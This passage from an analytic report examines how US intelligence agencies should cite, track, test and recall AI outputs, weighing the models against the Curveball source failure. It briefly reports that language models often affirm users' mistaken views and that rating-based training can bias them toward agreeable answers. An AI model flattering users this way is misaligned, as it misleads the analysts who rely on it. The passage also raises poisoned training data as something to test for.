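Disclosing every method is also impractical. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, notes that AI now sorts and searches so much data that an analyst may not know when it has shaped a finding, and that any statement about its use would be "uncertain at best." A sensible limit is to disclose the machine steps that the analyst knows about and whose failure would change the judgment. This would include machine translation of the decisive sentence, but usually not the ranking of search results.

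### A statement about intentions as a judgment

An analyst gives a language model forty cables about a coastal state and asks what the state's government plans to do. The model answers that the government intends to close a nearby strait to shipping before the end of the year. The cables report that the navy has recalled crews from leave and that a minister has threatened a closure, but none states that the government intends to close the strait. The model's answer is therefore a judgment, as Directive 203 uses the term.

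In McMahon's example, a surveillance team reports that an espionage suspect ran through stop lights, drove the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A summary that says he drove "evasively" adds an interpretation, as does the word "intends" in the case of the strait.

If the analyst writes "according to an AI model" and adds an endnote, she presents a conclusion as evidence, and someone else may later cite it as reporting. She should instead check the answer's assumptions and consider other explanations. The answer depends on the assumption that the minister's threats reflect real orders, but the government could plausibly be bargaining. If she still finds the conclusion convincing, she can state it as her own, with a likelihood term and citations to the cables, and if not, she should leave it out.

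*A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, by the former national security officers O'Neil, Lawler and Mears, argues instead that AI "doesn't give you answers. It gives you reports," and that officers should run it like an agent. This is good advice for handling a model but a poor guide to citing one. An agent's remark about a president's plans can be evidence because the agent may have heard the president discuss them, whereas the model in this example has only the forty cables. O'Neil and colleagues do agree that a person has to take responsibility for the conclusion.

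In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the National Intelligence University, doubts that ownership is enough. Pfaff calls generative AI a "co-author of analytic reasoning" because it affects how analysts frame a problem before they reach a conclusion, and wants reports to separate the AI's contributions from the human ones and describe the prompts. SCSP is more relaxed about early brainstorming, where it thinks plausible scenarios matter more than explainable ones. Both positions are reasonable, because a model's list of ten possible reasons for unrest isn't evidence for any of them, but it may keep the analyst from thinking of others.

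The CIA's plans make it harder to separate AI output from analysts' judgment. The agency's deputy director said in April 2026 that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts, but it will help draft key judgments," as Defense One reported. Drafting a key judgment takes a good deal of thinking, including about whether to open with "we assess."

### How far the Curveball comparison goes

The resemblance is closest in how material is passed along. Defense HUMINT regarded itself as a conduit for Curveball's reports, and others assumed that somebody had vetted him. An AI output may go from a vendor to a contractor, an agency's data office and then the analyst, and each can assume that another has tested the model. Directive 505 requires agencies to list their models in a central registry, but an analyst could easily mistake an entry there for proof of quality. ODNI also requires agencies to approve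 AI for a given use, which is better protection, but approval for counting aircraft on runways would be little evidence that a model can count trucks on a quay.

Detail misled people about Curveball, and it is an even worse guide to reliability with a language model. Britain's service had reason to give his technical descriptions some weight, since most liars would struggle to invent a workable machine. A language model can produce consistent technical detail in seconds, whether or not anything supports it. O'Neil and colleagues recall human sources who similarly filled gaps with plausible inference, and whose reports checked out for months before the errors emerged.

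Curveball also told analysts what they already believed. An analyst may give a language model such a belief in the question. Asking where Iraq is hiding its mobile plants, for example, assumes that it has some. O'Neil and colleagues cite a study in *Science* which found that eleven leading models often affirmed users' views even when the views were wrong. A classifier does not respond to an analyst's hopes in this way, but analysts can still be less critical of its flags because, as Ellison notes, people examine a result less closely when it matches their expectations.

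An agency can test a classifier more thoroughly than it could have tested Curveball. Even an officer with full access to him could not usefully have asked about a thousand other factories whose contents the CIA already knew, but an agency can run a classifier on thousands of photographs of known vehicles and count the mistakes. If the vendor forbids this, the analyst is in the same position as the CIA was with the BND. Testing is harder for questions about intentions, because agencies can collect pictures of confirmed launchers but seldom learn for certain what a government intended. O'Neil and colleagues also advise treating an updated model as a new source, because earlier findings about its reliability may no longer apply.

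Curveball wanted asylum. A model has no comparable stake in being believed, but its errors can still lean in one direction. Developers train many language models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. An analyst who wants to know which way a model is likely to err should therefore ask how it was trained.

A bad model can do more damage in one respect than Curveball, whose reports all concerned one weapons program in one country. A classifier that mistakes crane trucks for launchers may do so at every port where agencies use it, and the resulting reports can come from several offices and appear unrelated. But because the error is regular, testers have a better chance of finding it.

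The human-source analogy is therefore more useful for deciding who must vet a model than how to vet it. Somebody has to be responsible for the vetting, as somebody should have been for Curveball, but the work looks more like testing equipment than interviewing an agent.

### Sensors, databases and calibration

SCSP found a common view among practitioners that AI is "just another software tool" and that existing ways of adopting technology will do. History partly supports this view. NGA says it has used computer vision and machine learning for decades, and McMahon grants that processing data with technology is "nothing new for analysts." In *We Have Been Here Before*, Malphurs (2026) compares the AI question with a 1960 article on computers in the CIA's journal. Few analysts could explain the optics of a satellite camera or the inner workings of a database, and they are not expected to.

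A good instrument comes with calibration and known operating conditions. Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with known values and recording the difference. Engineers can photograph markers of known size on the ground and work out the smallest object that a camera will show. They can also predict how haze or a low angle will degrade the picture. An analyst doesn't need to understand the optics as long as she knows the resolution and when it applies.

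Testing can justify some of the same trust in a classifier. Testers can measure its errors on photographs whose contents they know, but the error rates they find apply only to similar photographs. No law of optics predicts how much worse the classifier will do when an army repaints its trucks or snow covers the ground, and its score might be 0.91 in either case.

NGA's pilot program for accrediting models is a step toward calibration. GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development* reports that the agency wants common standards for accuracy, precision and locational error, which is how far a reported position is from the true one. But in Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*, the director defines accreditation as an evaluation of a program's "model development and test procedures." Although sound procedures make a good model more likely, the analyst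 still needs the error figures for the kind of picture she is using.

Databases are a weaker precedent than sensors. An analyst can open the record that a search returns and see who wrote it and when, but a vendor's risk score may come with no record. Analysts also had long experience with databases and still reused the discredited major's report in 2002.

Language models are the furthest from calibrated instruments. Pangea Research notes that the same model can give a meaningfully different answer when the prompt or settings change, so a test of one configuration may be a poor guide to another. Pfaff raises the more basic objection that generative AI takes part in the reasoning, whereas earlier technology gave analysts more material to reason about. This objection does not depend on Pfaff's further claim that AI cannot think, which is less secure because it rests partly on language models'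 own answers to questions about themselves.

An analyst can describe a model as a tool, as she would any other instrument, if an agency has measured its performance on material like the case at hand. Without those measurements, calling the model a tool gives the reader no basis for deciding whether to trust it.

### McMahon's proposal and what came of it

McMahon, a senior analyst in the US government, wrote the 2024 paper as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, before ODNI issued either Directive 505 or the December 2024 citation standard. It takes two of Directive 203's nine standards, the one on separating information from assumptions and judgments and the one on considering alternatives. It then works out what a generative AI tool must do if an analyst who uses it is to meet them. The tool would have to:

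- cite the original documents, so that the analyst can check them and recreate the finding;
- mark exact quotations, and avoid characterizing the facts unless the analyst asks it to;
- give a basis for its characterizations, keep its assumptions consistent and revise them when new information arrives;
- separate information, assumptions and judgments in its answer;
- offer a plausible alternative and explain why it is weaker.

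McMahon also wants the tool's judgments to "make sense," meaning that they are plausible and fit the evidence and assumptions. This is the weakest criterion, because analysts found Curveball's reports plausible for years. The paper describes what analysts would need from a tool but reports no trial of one against these criteria, so it doesn't show whether any product could meet them.

The paper also proposes new text for the part of Directive 203 that requires objectivity. Under it, analysts who use generative AI to inform their judgments "must rely on their own, independent judgment" when writing the assessment. They must be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence, and must follow the intelligence community's AI ethics framework and their own agency's rules. McMahon deliberately limited the text to analysts' assessments, leaving out the mass of data that machines process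 beforehand. The text would apply to the statement about the strait but offers little help with describing the classifier's flag or the translated call.

Independence is also hard to verify. McMahon cites studies in which workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own, and an analyst who has read a fluent draft may sincerely believe she would have reached the same conclusion without it. O'Neil and colleagues suggest saving the prompt and the output, then recording separately what the people involved believe, so that a reviewer at least has something to compare.

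ODNI has since adopted some of the substance, mostly outside Directive 203:

| McMahon's proposal | Later developments |
|---|---|
| New text in Directive 203 | Absent from the published directive |
| Analysts stay accountable for their assessments | Directive 505 makes staff responsible for analysis they derive from AI, and says they must be able to challenge and reject its findings |
| Tools that allow analysts to meet the standards | Directive 505 requires this "when relevant," without detailed criteria |
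| AI training across the agencies | Directive 505 orders basic AI skills for different roles |
| A standing working group on AI and analytic standards | Directive 505 sets up a council of chief AI officers, whose remit is AI strategy, governance and risk |
| Two panels to imagine how AI tools might cause an intelligence failure | Directive 505 does not provide for them |

The December 2024 standard goes further than McMahon on citation. It covers both classification models and generative AI, according to Federal News Network. But it deals with public and commercial information, so it would apply more readily to the commercial classifier's flag than to a language model's reading of forty secret cables. The Cipher Brief credits Directive 505 with trying to close the gap between AI and the tradecraft standards, but says more work remains.

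Almost none of Directive 505 applies to AI that is free to the public, provided the agency has not modified it and uses it lawfully on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who asks a free chatbot about the strait, using only public information, may therefore fall outside the directive's accountability clause. McMahon's text would have covered her, because it applies to "any" generative AI tool that informs a judgment.

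## Recording what produced the output, and withdrawing it when it fails

In 2004, the agencies needed more than a month to track down about 100 raw reports from Curveball. An image classifier can produce 100 flags in minutes. To find the reports affected by a faulty version of the classifier, an agency needs a record of which version produced each flag and which reports used that flag.

ODNI covers most of this record in two documents. Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 tells analysts how to cite an AI tool, and Directive 505 tells agencies what to track about their models. A third document explains how to withdraw a faulty report, but it does not mention AI.

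### What analysts must cite under Standard 206-01

ODNI signed the standard on December 2, 2024. The 2017 version it replaced was not public, according to Federal News Network, and did not mention AI, according to Pangea Research. The new standard is therefore the first public US rule on citing AI in intelligence reports.

The citation has to give a reader enough detail to evaluate what the tool contributed and how far to trust the result. Pangea Research gives examples for several kinds of tool, and each detail has a practical use:

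| Tool | Details to record | Why they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision model | Training data, accuracy rate, the confidence threshold the analyst applied | Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 usually removes false alarms but also hides some real launchers |
| Facial recognition system | System, accuracy rate, confidence score, comparison database | The system can only name people who are in the database |
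| Generative AI | Model version, prompt, any standing instructions from the operator | A request to summarize "the threats" in forty cables will leave out the reassuring ones |
| Commercial screening platform | Platform, version, filters | A filter can remove the record that would have changed the result |

*ICS 206–01*, a blog post for open-source practitioners, also lists precision and recall for machine learning in general. Precision is the share of a tool's flags that are right. Recall here means the share of real launchers that the tool finds, not the withdrawal of a report.

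*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's article for the software vendor Babel Street, reproduces ODNI's sample descriptor for a generative tool. The sample names an invented platform, TalkXYZ, and quotes the prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing and its history with citations from National Geographic. It omits which model produced the report, how often the platform gets history wrong, and whether the citations were genuine.

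ODNI's sample for an ordinary website is better than the Beijing sample. It includes a warning that guest authors on a think tank's platform do original, factual research but often write from the think tank's policy position, which helps a reader decide how to weigh their work. An analyst could follow the Beijing sample faithfully and still give the reader almost no basis for judging the answer.

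Under the same standard, a citation for data from a company that resells other people's data should state who owns or created the original data, where it is stored, and what the company changed or added. For the tanker with a risk score of 87, the analyst would name the ship-tracking and ownership records behind the score and explain that the vendor added the score. Pangea Research advises naming a platform's underlying sources as far as the analyst knows them, though she may not know any if the vendor is secretive.

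Not every product needs this much detail. Pangea Research says a full assessment needs descriptors, a daily media summary needs only to identify its sources, and an internal research database needs only good metadata. Mason interprets the standard more strictly and applies the citation rules to databases too. The stricter reading is safer for AI outputs. If a classifier's flags go into a database without the classifier's version number, an analyst who cites one a year later may not be able to tell which version produced it.

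ODNI limited the standard to public information, commercial information and open-source intelligence. Commercial information includes data that a company supplies only to the government. The standard does not cover secret cables, so an analyst who has a model summarize them must instead follow Directive 206, whose standard endnote has no set place for a model version or a prompt.

### What agencies must track under Directive 505

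ODNI issued Directive 505 on January 17, 2025, and later amended it to remove references to its diversity office. The amendment left the provisions on records alone. They cover much of what a recall would need, with some large gaps:

| Provision | What agencies must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when the intelligence community's AI produced or substantially influenced data | AI that a vendor or foreign service used before handing the data over |
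| Traceability | Keep track of which data went into AI and which outputs came from it, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Who decides what is practicable |
| Model registry | Document every model in a central inventory | The contents of an entry, which the community's chief AI officer decides |
| Audits | Audit their AI periodically and let their own staff verify the results | How often, and whether other agencies' analysts can see the results |
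| Warning of changes | Give at least 30 days' notice of expected changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work or degrade a community function | Smaller changes that still affect a particular judgment |
| Analytic standards | Design and deploy AI, when relevant, so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206 | How an agency would demonstrate this |

Traceability matters most when a model fails. A classifier's output is fairly simple to trace, because each flag belongs to one photograph, but a language model's summary is harder. One sentence may draw on thirty cables, and the model may have left out ten others because of something in the prompt. The agency can still record which forty cables it gave the model, even if nobody can establish how much each one contributed.

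The warnings may never reach the analysts whose assessments rely on the model. An agency notifies the community's chief AI officer, who may then tell the chief AI officers of the other agencies, but the directive does not require anyone to tell the analysts. An update could also improve a classifier on average but make it worse at recognizing trucks under tarpaulins, which probably would not count as a serious disruption.

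Agencies must also tell users how to report problems with a model's performance and must respond to inaccurate outputs. Many recalls would begin with these user reports, since an analyst who opens the photograph may be the first to notice that the supposed launcher is a crane truck. But the directive's remedy is to fix the model, and it does not mention the intelligence reports that already relied on the model.

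Almost none of these requirements apply to free public tools. An analyst who uses a free chatbot should save the prompt and the answer herself, because the agency may have no other record of them.

### Whether the rules are still in force

Both documents appear to be in force. ODNI's official list still included them in July 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' list marks two other directives as withdrawn in January 2025, but not these two.

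Part of Directive 505 nevertheless depends on a policy that has been rescinded. The directive requires agencies to manage AI risk under a framework that must incorporate National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden administration policy on AI, and to assess the effects of their AI in a way consistent with that policy. President Trump rescinded the policy and its "associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5.

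The provisions on notice, traceability, the registry and audits do not refer to the rescinded policy, so they are more likely to remain in force. Directive 505 also cites statutes and an older executive order as its authority. But "associated guidance" could be read broadly, and agencies must make all their relevant policies consistent with the new memorandum. The memorandum gave officials until early September to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems.

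The change creates a problem for free public tools. The risk framework was the only part of Directive 505 that applied to them, and the new memorandum undercuts that part most clearly.

But a presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute. Under the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence must set conditions for retraining and retiring models, minimum documentation for products bought from outside companies, and guidelines for tracking what else is affected when an agency retrains or retires a model. The tracking guidelines come close to what a recall needs, but the law refers to "adjacent systems, capabilities, or processes" and does not mention finished reports.

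### Where the record breaks

If the BND questioned an informant like Curveball today, it might put his Arabic through a translation program before writing its summaries. Directive 505 does not bind a foreign service, and its notice rule covers only the intelligence community's own AI, so the American agency that received the summaries would have to ask the BND whether it had used AI. Even a proper notice is easy to lose, because a watermark on a translated transcript does not carry over when an analyst retypes a sentence into a draft.

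Buying a model from a vendor can also leave gaps in the record. The *SAFEAI Full Report* from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, says most organizations will acquire large language models with "little or no method" of determining the risks of running them, because training a new one costs so much. MITRE is mainly concerned there with security, such as malicious code hidden in a model, but the same lack of knowledge affects sourcing. An analyst who does not know what a classifier was trained on cannot tell whether the training data included the kind of truck in her photograph. If the vendor refuses to disclose the training data, the record should include the refusal, so that a later reader does not think the information was left out by mistake.

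Analysts may not notice when a vendor replaces the model behind a product but keeps the product's name, so an endnote that gives only the name could refer to several different models. The White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help a great deal if contracting officers wrote the clause well and passed on news of updates. But the government can approve an update without any analyst hearing of it, and people may disagree about which changes count as material. The same memorandum calls for quickly adopting advanced models from multiple vendors and for exchanges through which agencies share models, so there will be more versions to track and more places where a faulty one might be in use.

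When a vendor retires a model, an agency may no longer be able to run it. The agency can ask for the contract to include a frozen copy of the model or continued access to it. Without either, the agency has only the outputs it saved.

Even with the right version, running the same prompt again may not reproduce the answer. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent an open language model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They set its "temperature," which controls randomness, to zero, so the model should always have picked the most likely next word. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

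The 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. They differed because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding. A tiny difference in rounding can change which word comes next. When the researchers changed the software to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers matched, but the software ran more slowly.

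The experiment measured differences in wording, not accuracy, and both birthplaces are correct. Summaries of cables might also vary in harmless ways, but an analyst cannot assume so. If someone reruns a prompt and gets a different answer, that doesn't show that the analyst misreported the first one. It is easier to check the analyst's account against a saved copy of the original output than to try to recreate that output.

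For rapidly changing sources, Standard 206-01 keeps Directive 206's one-year minimum retention period and counts it from the date of the report. One year would have been too short for Curveball. The agencies first relied on him in an assessment of December 2000 and recalled his reports in May 2004, so under such a rule they could have discarded the supporting records more than two years before the recall. Text outputs and log entries take up little space, so an agency has little reason to delete them while anyone still uses the report.

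### Outdated data and the Minab school strike

A complete record of the model would not show that someone had given it old information. Such an error may have contributed to the American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that began on February 28, 2026.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

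Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike and said a human makes the final decision.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether an AI output pointed to the school, whether a person chose it from an old list, or who received the warnings. Palantir's statement and the press reports could both be true, because software can work as designed on information that is years out of date. Even if both are true, it would still be unclear whether the system should have warned its users that the information was old.

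Targeting is different from writing finished intelligence, and Directive 206 may not have applied to anything in this process, but the case still shows why one date is not enough. A record needs the date of the underlying photograph or report, the date someone last confirmed it, and the date the model produced its output. If a system shows only the output date, a ten-year-old description of a building can look current.

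### The rules for recalling a report

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020) replaced a memorandum that ODNI issued in August 2005, a few months after the presidential commission reported on Iraq. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* still lists it, with the same notice that policies are under review.

Defense HUMINT issued a "fabrication notice" about the former Iraqi major but left his report uncorrected in the databases. Agencies may no longer give a warning that title and must choose from five terms, two of which concern the content of a report. A substantive revision changes the content without invalidating the report. A substantive recall withdraws the whole report because the agency has "significant concerns" that the information is inaccurate, the source is untrustworthy or the analysis is unsound.

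Every notice must go to everyone who received the original report and include the reason, instructions for recipients and a contact. Agencies must also be able to find their own reports that repeat or rely on a recalled one, and must promptly tell the readers of those reports. ODNI's plan includes a central database where anyone relying on a report can check whether an agency has recalled it.

These rules would have prevented much of what happened with the major. They are harder to apply to a model because agencies recall products, and a flag on an analyst's screen is not a product until someone sends it out. If version 4.2 of a classifier fails, the agency has to find each report that relied on it and issue a separate notice for every one that needs withdrawing.

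### From a faulty model to the reports that used it

Suppose that the commercial classifier from the port turns out to have a fault. An agency could combine the 2020 rules with its records of the model in the following way:

1. **Define the fault.** Testers find that version 4.2, in use from February 10 to June 3, often labels covered crane trucks as launchers. They run versions 4.1 and 4.3 on the same photographs, because the fault may have started earlier or survived the update.
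2. **Stop the affected use and save the evidence.** The agency stops using the classifier for covered vehicles. It asks the vendor to keep version 4.2 available, and copies the logs before anything deletes them automatically.
3. **List the outputs.** Staff search the logs for every "launcher" flag that version 4.2 produced on a covered vehicle. They find 300.
4. **Trace the outputs forward.** Staff search endnotes for those 300 flags and find 12 of them, in nine reports. They then look for reports that cite those nine, and find 20. They repeat the search until it turns up nothing new, and they ask the authors about briefings that left no endnotes.
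5. **Return to the original material.** Analysts who did not write the reports examine the 12 photographs, along with any later pictures of the same vehicles. They sort the flags into right, wrong and impossible to settle.
6. **Reassess each report.** The authors consider whether each judgment would stand without the doubtful flags, starting with the nine reports and continuing through the 20 that cited them.
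7. **Send the notices.** Each notice goes to all the original recipients, including any foreign partners and companies. Staff link it to the original report and enter it in the central database.
8. **Clean up the other systems.** Staff remove recalled reports from the collections that language models search and from any training data. They also add the fault to the model's registry entry, where the next office to consider using it can find it.

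The last step has no close equivalent in the Curveball case. Analysts reused the major's report because they did not remember the notice about him. A language model that searches old reports will not account for the notice either, and could quote a withdrawn report in a fluent summary that does not mention the withdrawal.

Reassessment can lead to several results:

| Finding | Suitable action |
|---|---|
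| A main judgment no longer has adequate support | Substantive recall |
| One paragraph or minor judgment is wrong, but the report remains valid | Substantive revision |
| An analyst can see the launcher in the photograph | Keep the report and record the check |
| Nobody can settle whether the flag was right, and a main judgment depends on it | Substantive recall |

ODNI's threshold is significant concern, not proof that the information is false, so the final row applies even if it seems harsh. Waiting for more certainty delayed the Curveball recall by months, and an agency might never become certain about the 12 covered trucks.

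ODNI's five terms do not include a warning that a report is under review. An agency must therefore either leave a doubtful report in circulation while it investigates, or recall it at once and perhaps publish it again later. Recalling all 29 reports on the first day would protect readers from a bad judgment, but if most turned out to be sound, readers might take the next recall less seriously. A sensible compromise is to immediately recall the reports in which the flag was the main support for an important judgment, and to check the others first.

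The search in step 4 works only if analysts cited the flags. Directive 206 requires an endnote when a judgment depends on a source, so a flag that an analyst treated as a source should be easy to find. Methods are harder to trace. If a translation program proves faulty, the endnotes may cite the intercepted calls but not the program. The agency would then have to compare the program's logs with every report that cited those calls. Recording the program and its version in a searchable field, even one hidden from readers, would avoid most of that work.

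Recall notices have a similar limitation. ODNI's *Revision Recall* describes a common data format for them, which includes the report's title, the type of notice, the date, the reason and any action required. A model's name and version could go under the reason. But if one office writes "classifier error" and another writes "version 4.2," nobody can easily list all the recalls that one fault caused.

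Responsibility is also split. The 2020 memorandum requires each agency to name a person or office to handle recalls, while Directive 505 makes an agency's chief AI officer responsible for overseeing the response to inaccurate outputs. Directive 505 does not mention the recall memorandum. Unless an agency connects the two jobs, the chief AI officer could fix the classifier and close the case without the recall office learning that reports needed to be withdrawn.

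Missed launchers are the hardest errors to trace. If version 4.2 also missed real launchers under snow, analysts had no flag to cite. The agency would have to list the snowy photographs that the classifier processed without flagging, then look for reports in which analysts stated or assumed that there were no launchers at those places. It can do this only if its logs include the photographs that the classifier did not flag.

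## Testing a system whose workings cannot be inspected

An agency that cannot see inside a model can still find out how often it is wrong. The presidential commission's *Case Study* of the Iraq failure divides asset validation between analysts, who check a source's account, and collectors, who check his access, reliability, motives and freedom from hostile control. Each check has a counterpart for a model, and most of the counterparts need only inputs and outputs:

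| Check on an agent | Check on a model | How to do it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Does he have the access he claims? | Do the training data and the input cover this kind of case? | Ask which places, dates and sensors the training data included; check that the object would be visible at the photograph's resolution |
| Have his earlier reports held up? | How does it score on cases with known answers? | Run it on cases the vendor has never seen, and count misses and false alarms separately |
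| What are his motives? | Which way do its errors lean? | Compare the number of alarming mistakes with the number of reassuring ones |
| Does someone else control him? | Has anyone poisoned its training data or disguised the input? | Find out who could have altered the data; test it on decoys and camouflage |
| Is his story consistent? | Does the answer survive a change of wording? | Ask neutrally, then in ways that favor each answer, several times each |
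| Has his situation changed? | Do present conditions match the test conditions? | Retest after each update, and for the region, season and sensor at hand |

Asking the model to explain itself is not on the list, because an explanation is one more output that needs testing.

### Sensitivity, false alarms and base rates

Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of weapons sites that a classifier flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent sites that it flags. A vendor can measure both. To work out how likely a flag is to be right, an analyst also needs the base rate, which is the share of weapons sites among all the sites examined.

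Suppose a classifier scans satellite photographs of 10,000 industrial sites, of which 20 are weapons-related. It detects 18 of those 20, or 90 percent. The vendor reports no false alarms on 150 test sites.

A test on 150 innocent sites is too small to show that every flag is right, even if it produces no false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were 2 percent, each site would have a 98 percent chance of passing without a flag. The chance that all 150 would pass is 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5 percent. Statisticians conventionally use 5 percent as the cutoff for ruling a rate out, so a test with no false alarms would rule out rates above about 2 percent but not lower ones.

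Medical researchers use a shortcut for this calculation called the "rule of three." According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if nobody in a trial of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the upper 95 percent limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. For 150 sites, the limit is about 3/150, or 2 percent.

A 2 percent false-alarm rate sounds good. But there are 9,980 innocent sites, so it would produce about 200 false flags beside the 18 true ones. Only 18 flags in 218, or about 8 percent, would be right. The same calculation as a formula is:

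share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, this is (0.9 × 0.002) ÷ (0.9 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.998), or about 0.08.

The vendor's clean result is also compatible with much better classifiers:

| True false-alarm rate | Chance of no false alarms on 150 innocent sites | False flags among 9,980 innocent sites | Share of all flags that are right |
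|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | 10 | 64% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 50 | 27% |
| 1% | 22% | 100 | 15% |
| 2% | 5% | 200 | 8% |

The 8 percent is the worst-case end of a range, so nobody should quote it as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety practice, warns that the rule of three can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The analyst also cannot tell from the vendor's test whether the classifier's flags are mostly right or mostly wrong.

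At least half of the flags will be right only if the classifier raises no more than 18 false alarms across the 9,980 innocent sites, a rate of 0.18 percent. To show that the rate is this low, the vendor would need a larger test, with about 1,660 innocent sites and no false alarms.

The 150 test cases may also be weaker evidence than they appear. If 50 of them were weapons sites, only 100 could have produced a false alarm, and the upper limit on the false alarm rate rises to 3 percent. If the vendor used ten photographs of each of 15 factories, the test was closer to 15 independent cases than to 150. The vendor must also have measured both rates at the same threshold, because if each figure came from the more flattering setting, no single setting would produce both.

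The 90 percent figure needs the same scrutiny. If it comes from a test in which the classifier found nine of ten known weapons sites, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. At 56 percent, the classifier would find about 11 of the 20 sites.

### What the flag is still good for

Even in the pessimistic case, the classifier is useful for choosing which sites to examine, though a flag is a poor basis for telling the president what is there. A flag raises the chance that a site is weapons-related from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 12. Analysts can examine 218 sites instead of 10,000 and miss only two of the real ones.

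Intelligence agencies have faced this problem with lie detectors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 20 of whom are serious security violators. A test more accurate than polygraphs are in practice, with its threshold set to catch 16 of the 20, would also implicate about 1,600 loyal employees. About 1 percent of the people who failed the test would be guilty.

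The council found that the base rate affected this result far more than the test's accuracy or threshold did. In another of its examples, 81 percent of the people the same test identified as deceptive would be guilty if half of those tested were guilty, but only 0.4 percent would be if one in 1,000 were.

The accuracy of the site classifier's flags depends on the base rate in the same way. Suppose other intelligence has already reduced the 10,000 sites to 40 suspects, including all 20 real ones. The classifier would still flag 18 of the real sites, but at a 2 percent false-alarm rate it would probably flag none or one of the other 20. Nearly every flag would be right. An analyst who describes a flag should therefore find out whether the site was already under suspicion or the flag came from a sweep of the whole country.

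This calculation is somewhat too generous, because innocent sites that look suspicious to people may also look suspicious to a classifier. A false-alarm rate measured on bakeries and furniture factories would be too low for a fertilizer plant with high fences and armed guards. The agency should include many fertilizer plants in the test.

### Why weapons programs are a hard case

A classifier for crane trucks is easy to test because they are common and nobody hides them. Testing a classifier for weapons sites is harder because the sites are rare and governments work hard to hide them.

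Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enriching uranium and reprocessing plutonium usually require large buildings or produce emissions that sensors can detect, but the final work of making a weapon can take place in small laboratories or at scattered sites. A classifier that finds 90 percent of known enrichment plants may therefore find very few of the workshops where a bomb is assembled, and a single sensitivity figure would not show this difference.

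The known examples are also a biased sample, because someone has to discover a site before it can enter a test set. Before 1991, for example, Iraq ran an extensive secret nuclear program that international inspectors largely missed. Sites that remain hidden tend to be better hidden than those in the test set, so measured sensitivity is likely too high.

A related problem is that satellite photographs of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz have been widely published, so a model may have learned to recognize Natanz without learning much about enrichment plants. Testers can guard against this by keeping every picture from one country out of the training data and then testing the model on that country. An agency that buys a finished model may not be able to do this, but it can test the model on photographs that were never public.

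Biological weapons are even harder to detect. The Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that biological work is often indistinguishable from legitimate research and that a laboratory can be cleaned up rapidly. Photographs of a vaccine plant and a weapons plant might therefore show no difference that a classifier could use. A good test would reveal this problem but could not fix it.

The known answers in a test set can be wrong. In May 2003 the CIA described two trailers captured in Iraq as probable mobile biological weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs of them and picked out components like those he had described. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons after the invasion, later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built only to make hydrogen. If testers had added the trailers to a test set in May 2003 as confirmed weapons plants, a classifier that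 mistook hydrogen generators for weapons equipment would have been marked correct on both.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and mark an undiscovered weapons site as innocent. They would then count a correct flag there as a false alarm. Readers of the test results need to know how the testers established the answers and whether anyone visited the sites.

Developers can work around the shortage of examples by teaching a model what ordinary activity looks like. Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* describes a model trained on the trade records of companies with no known connection to nuclear weapons. The model flagged unusual shipments, experts screened them, and the US Commerce Department eventually added four entities to its list. The screening was essential because a shipment can be unusual for many innocent reasons.

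Lyman, a critic quoted in the article, points out that adversaries who know about such a system could change their behavior to disguise the signals it detects. A test on past smugglers is therefore weaker evidence of how well the system will detect current ones, particularly after a magazine has described the method.

### When conditions differ from the test

A model can also fail when nobody is trying to fool it. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) examines a satellite-image model from NASA and IBM that others had already adapted to identify crops. The adaptation used about 5,000 samples, all from the United States. The model takes three images from different dates and assigns each patch of ground to one of 13 classes, such as corn, forest or open water.

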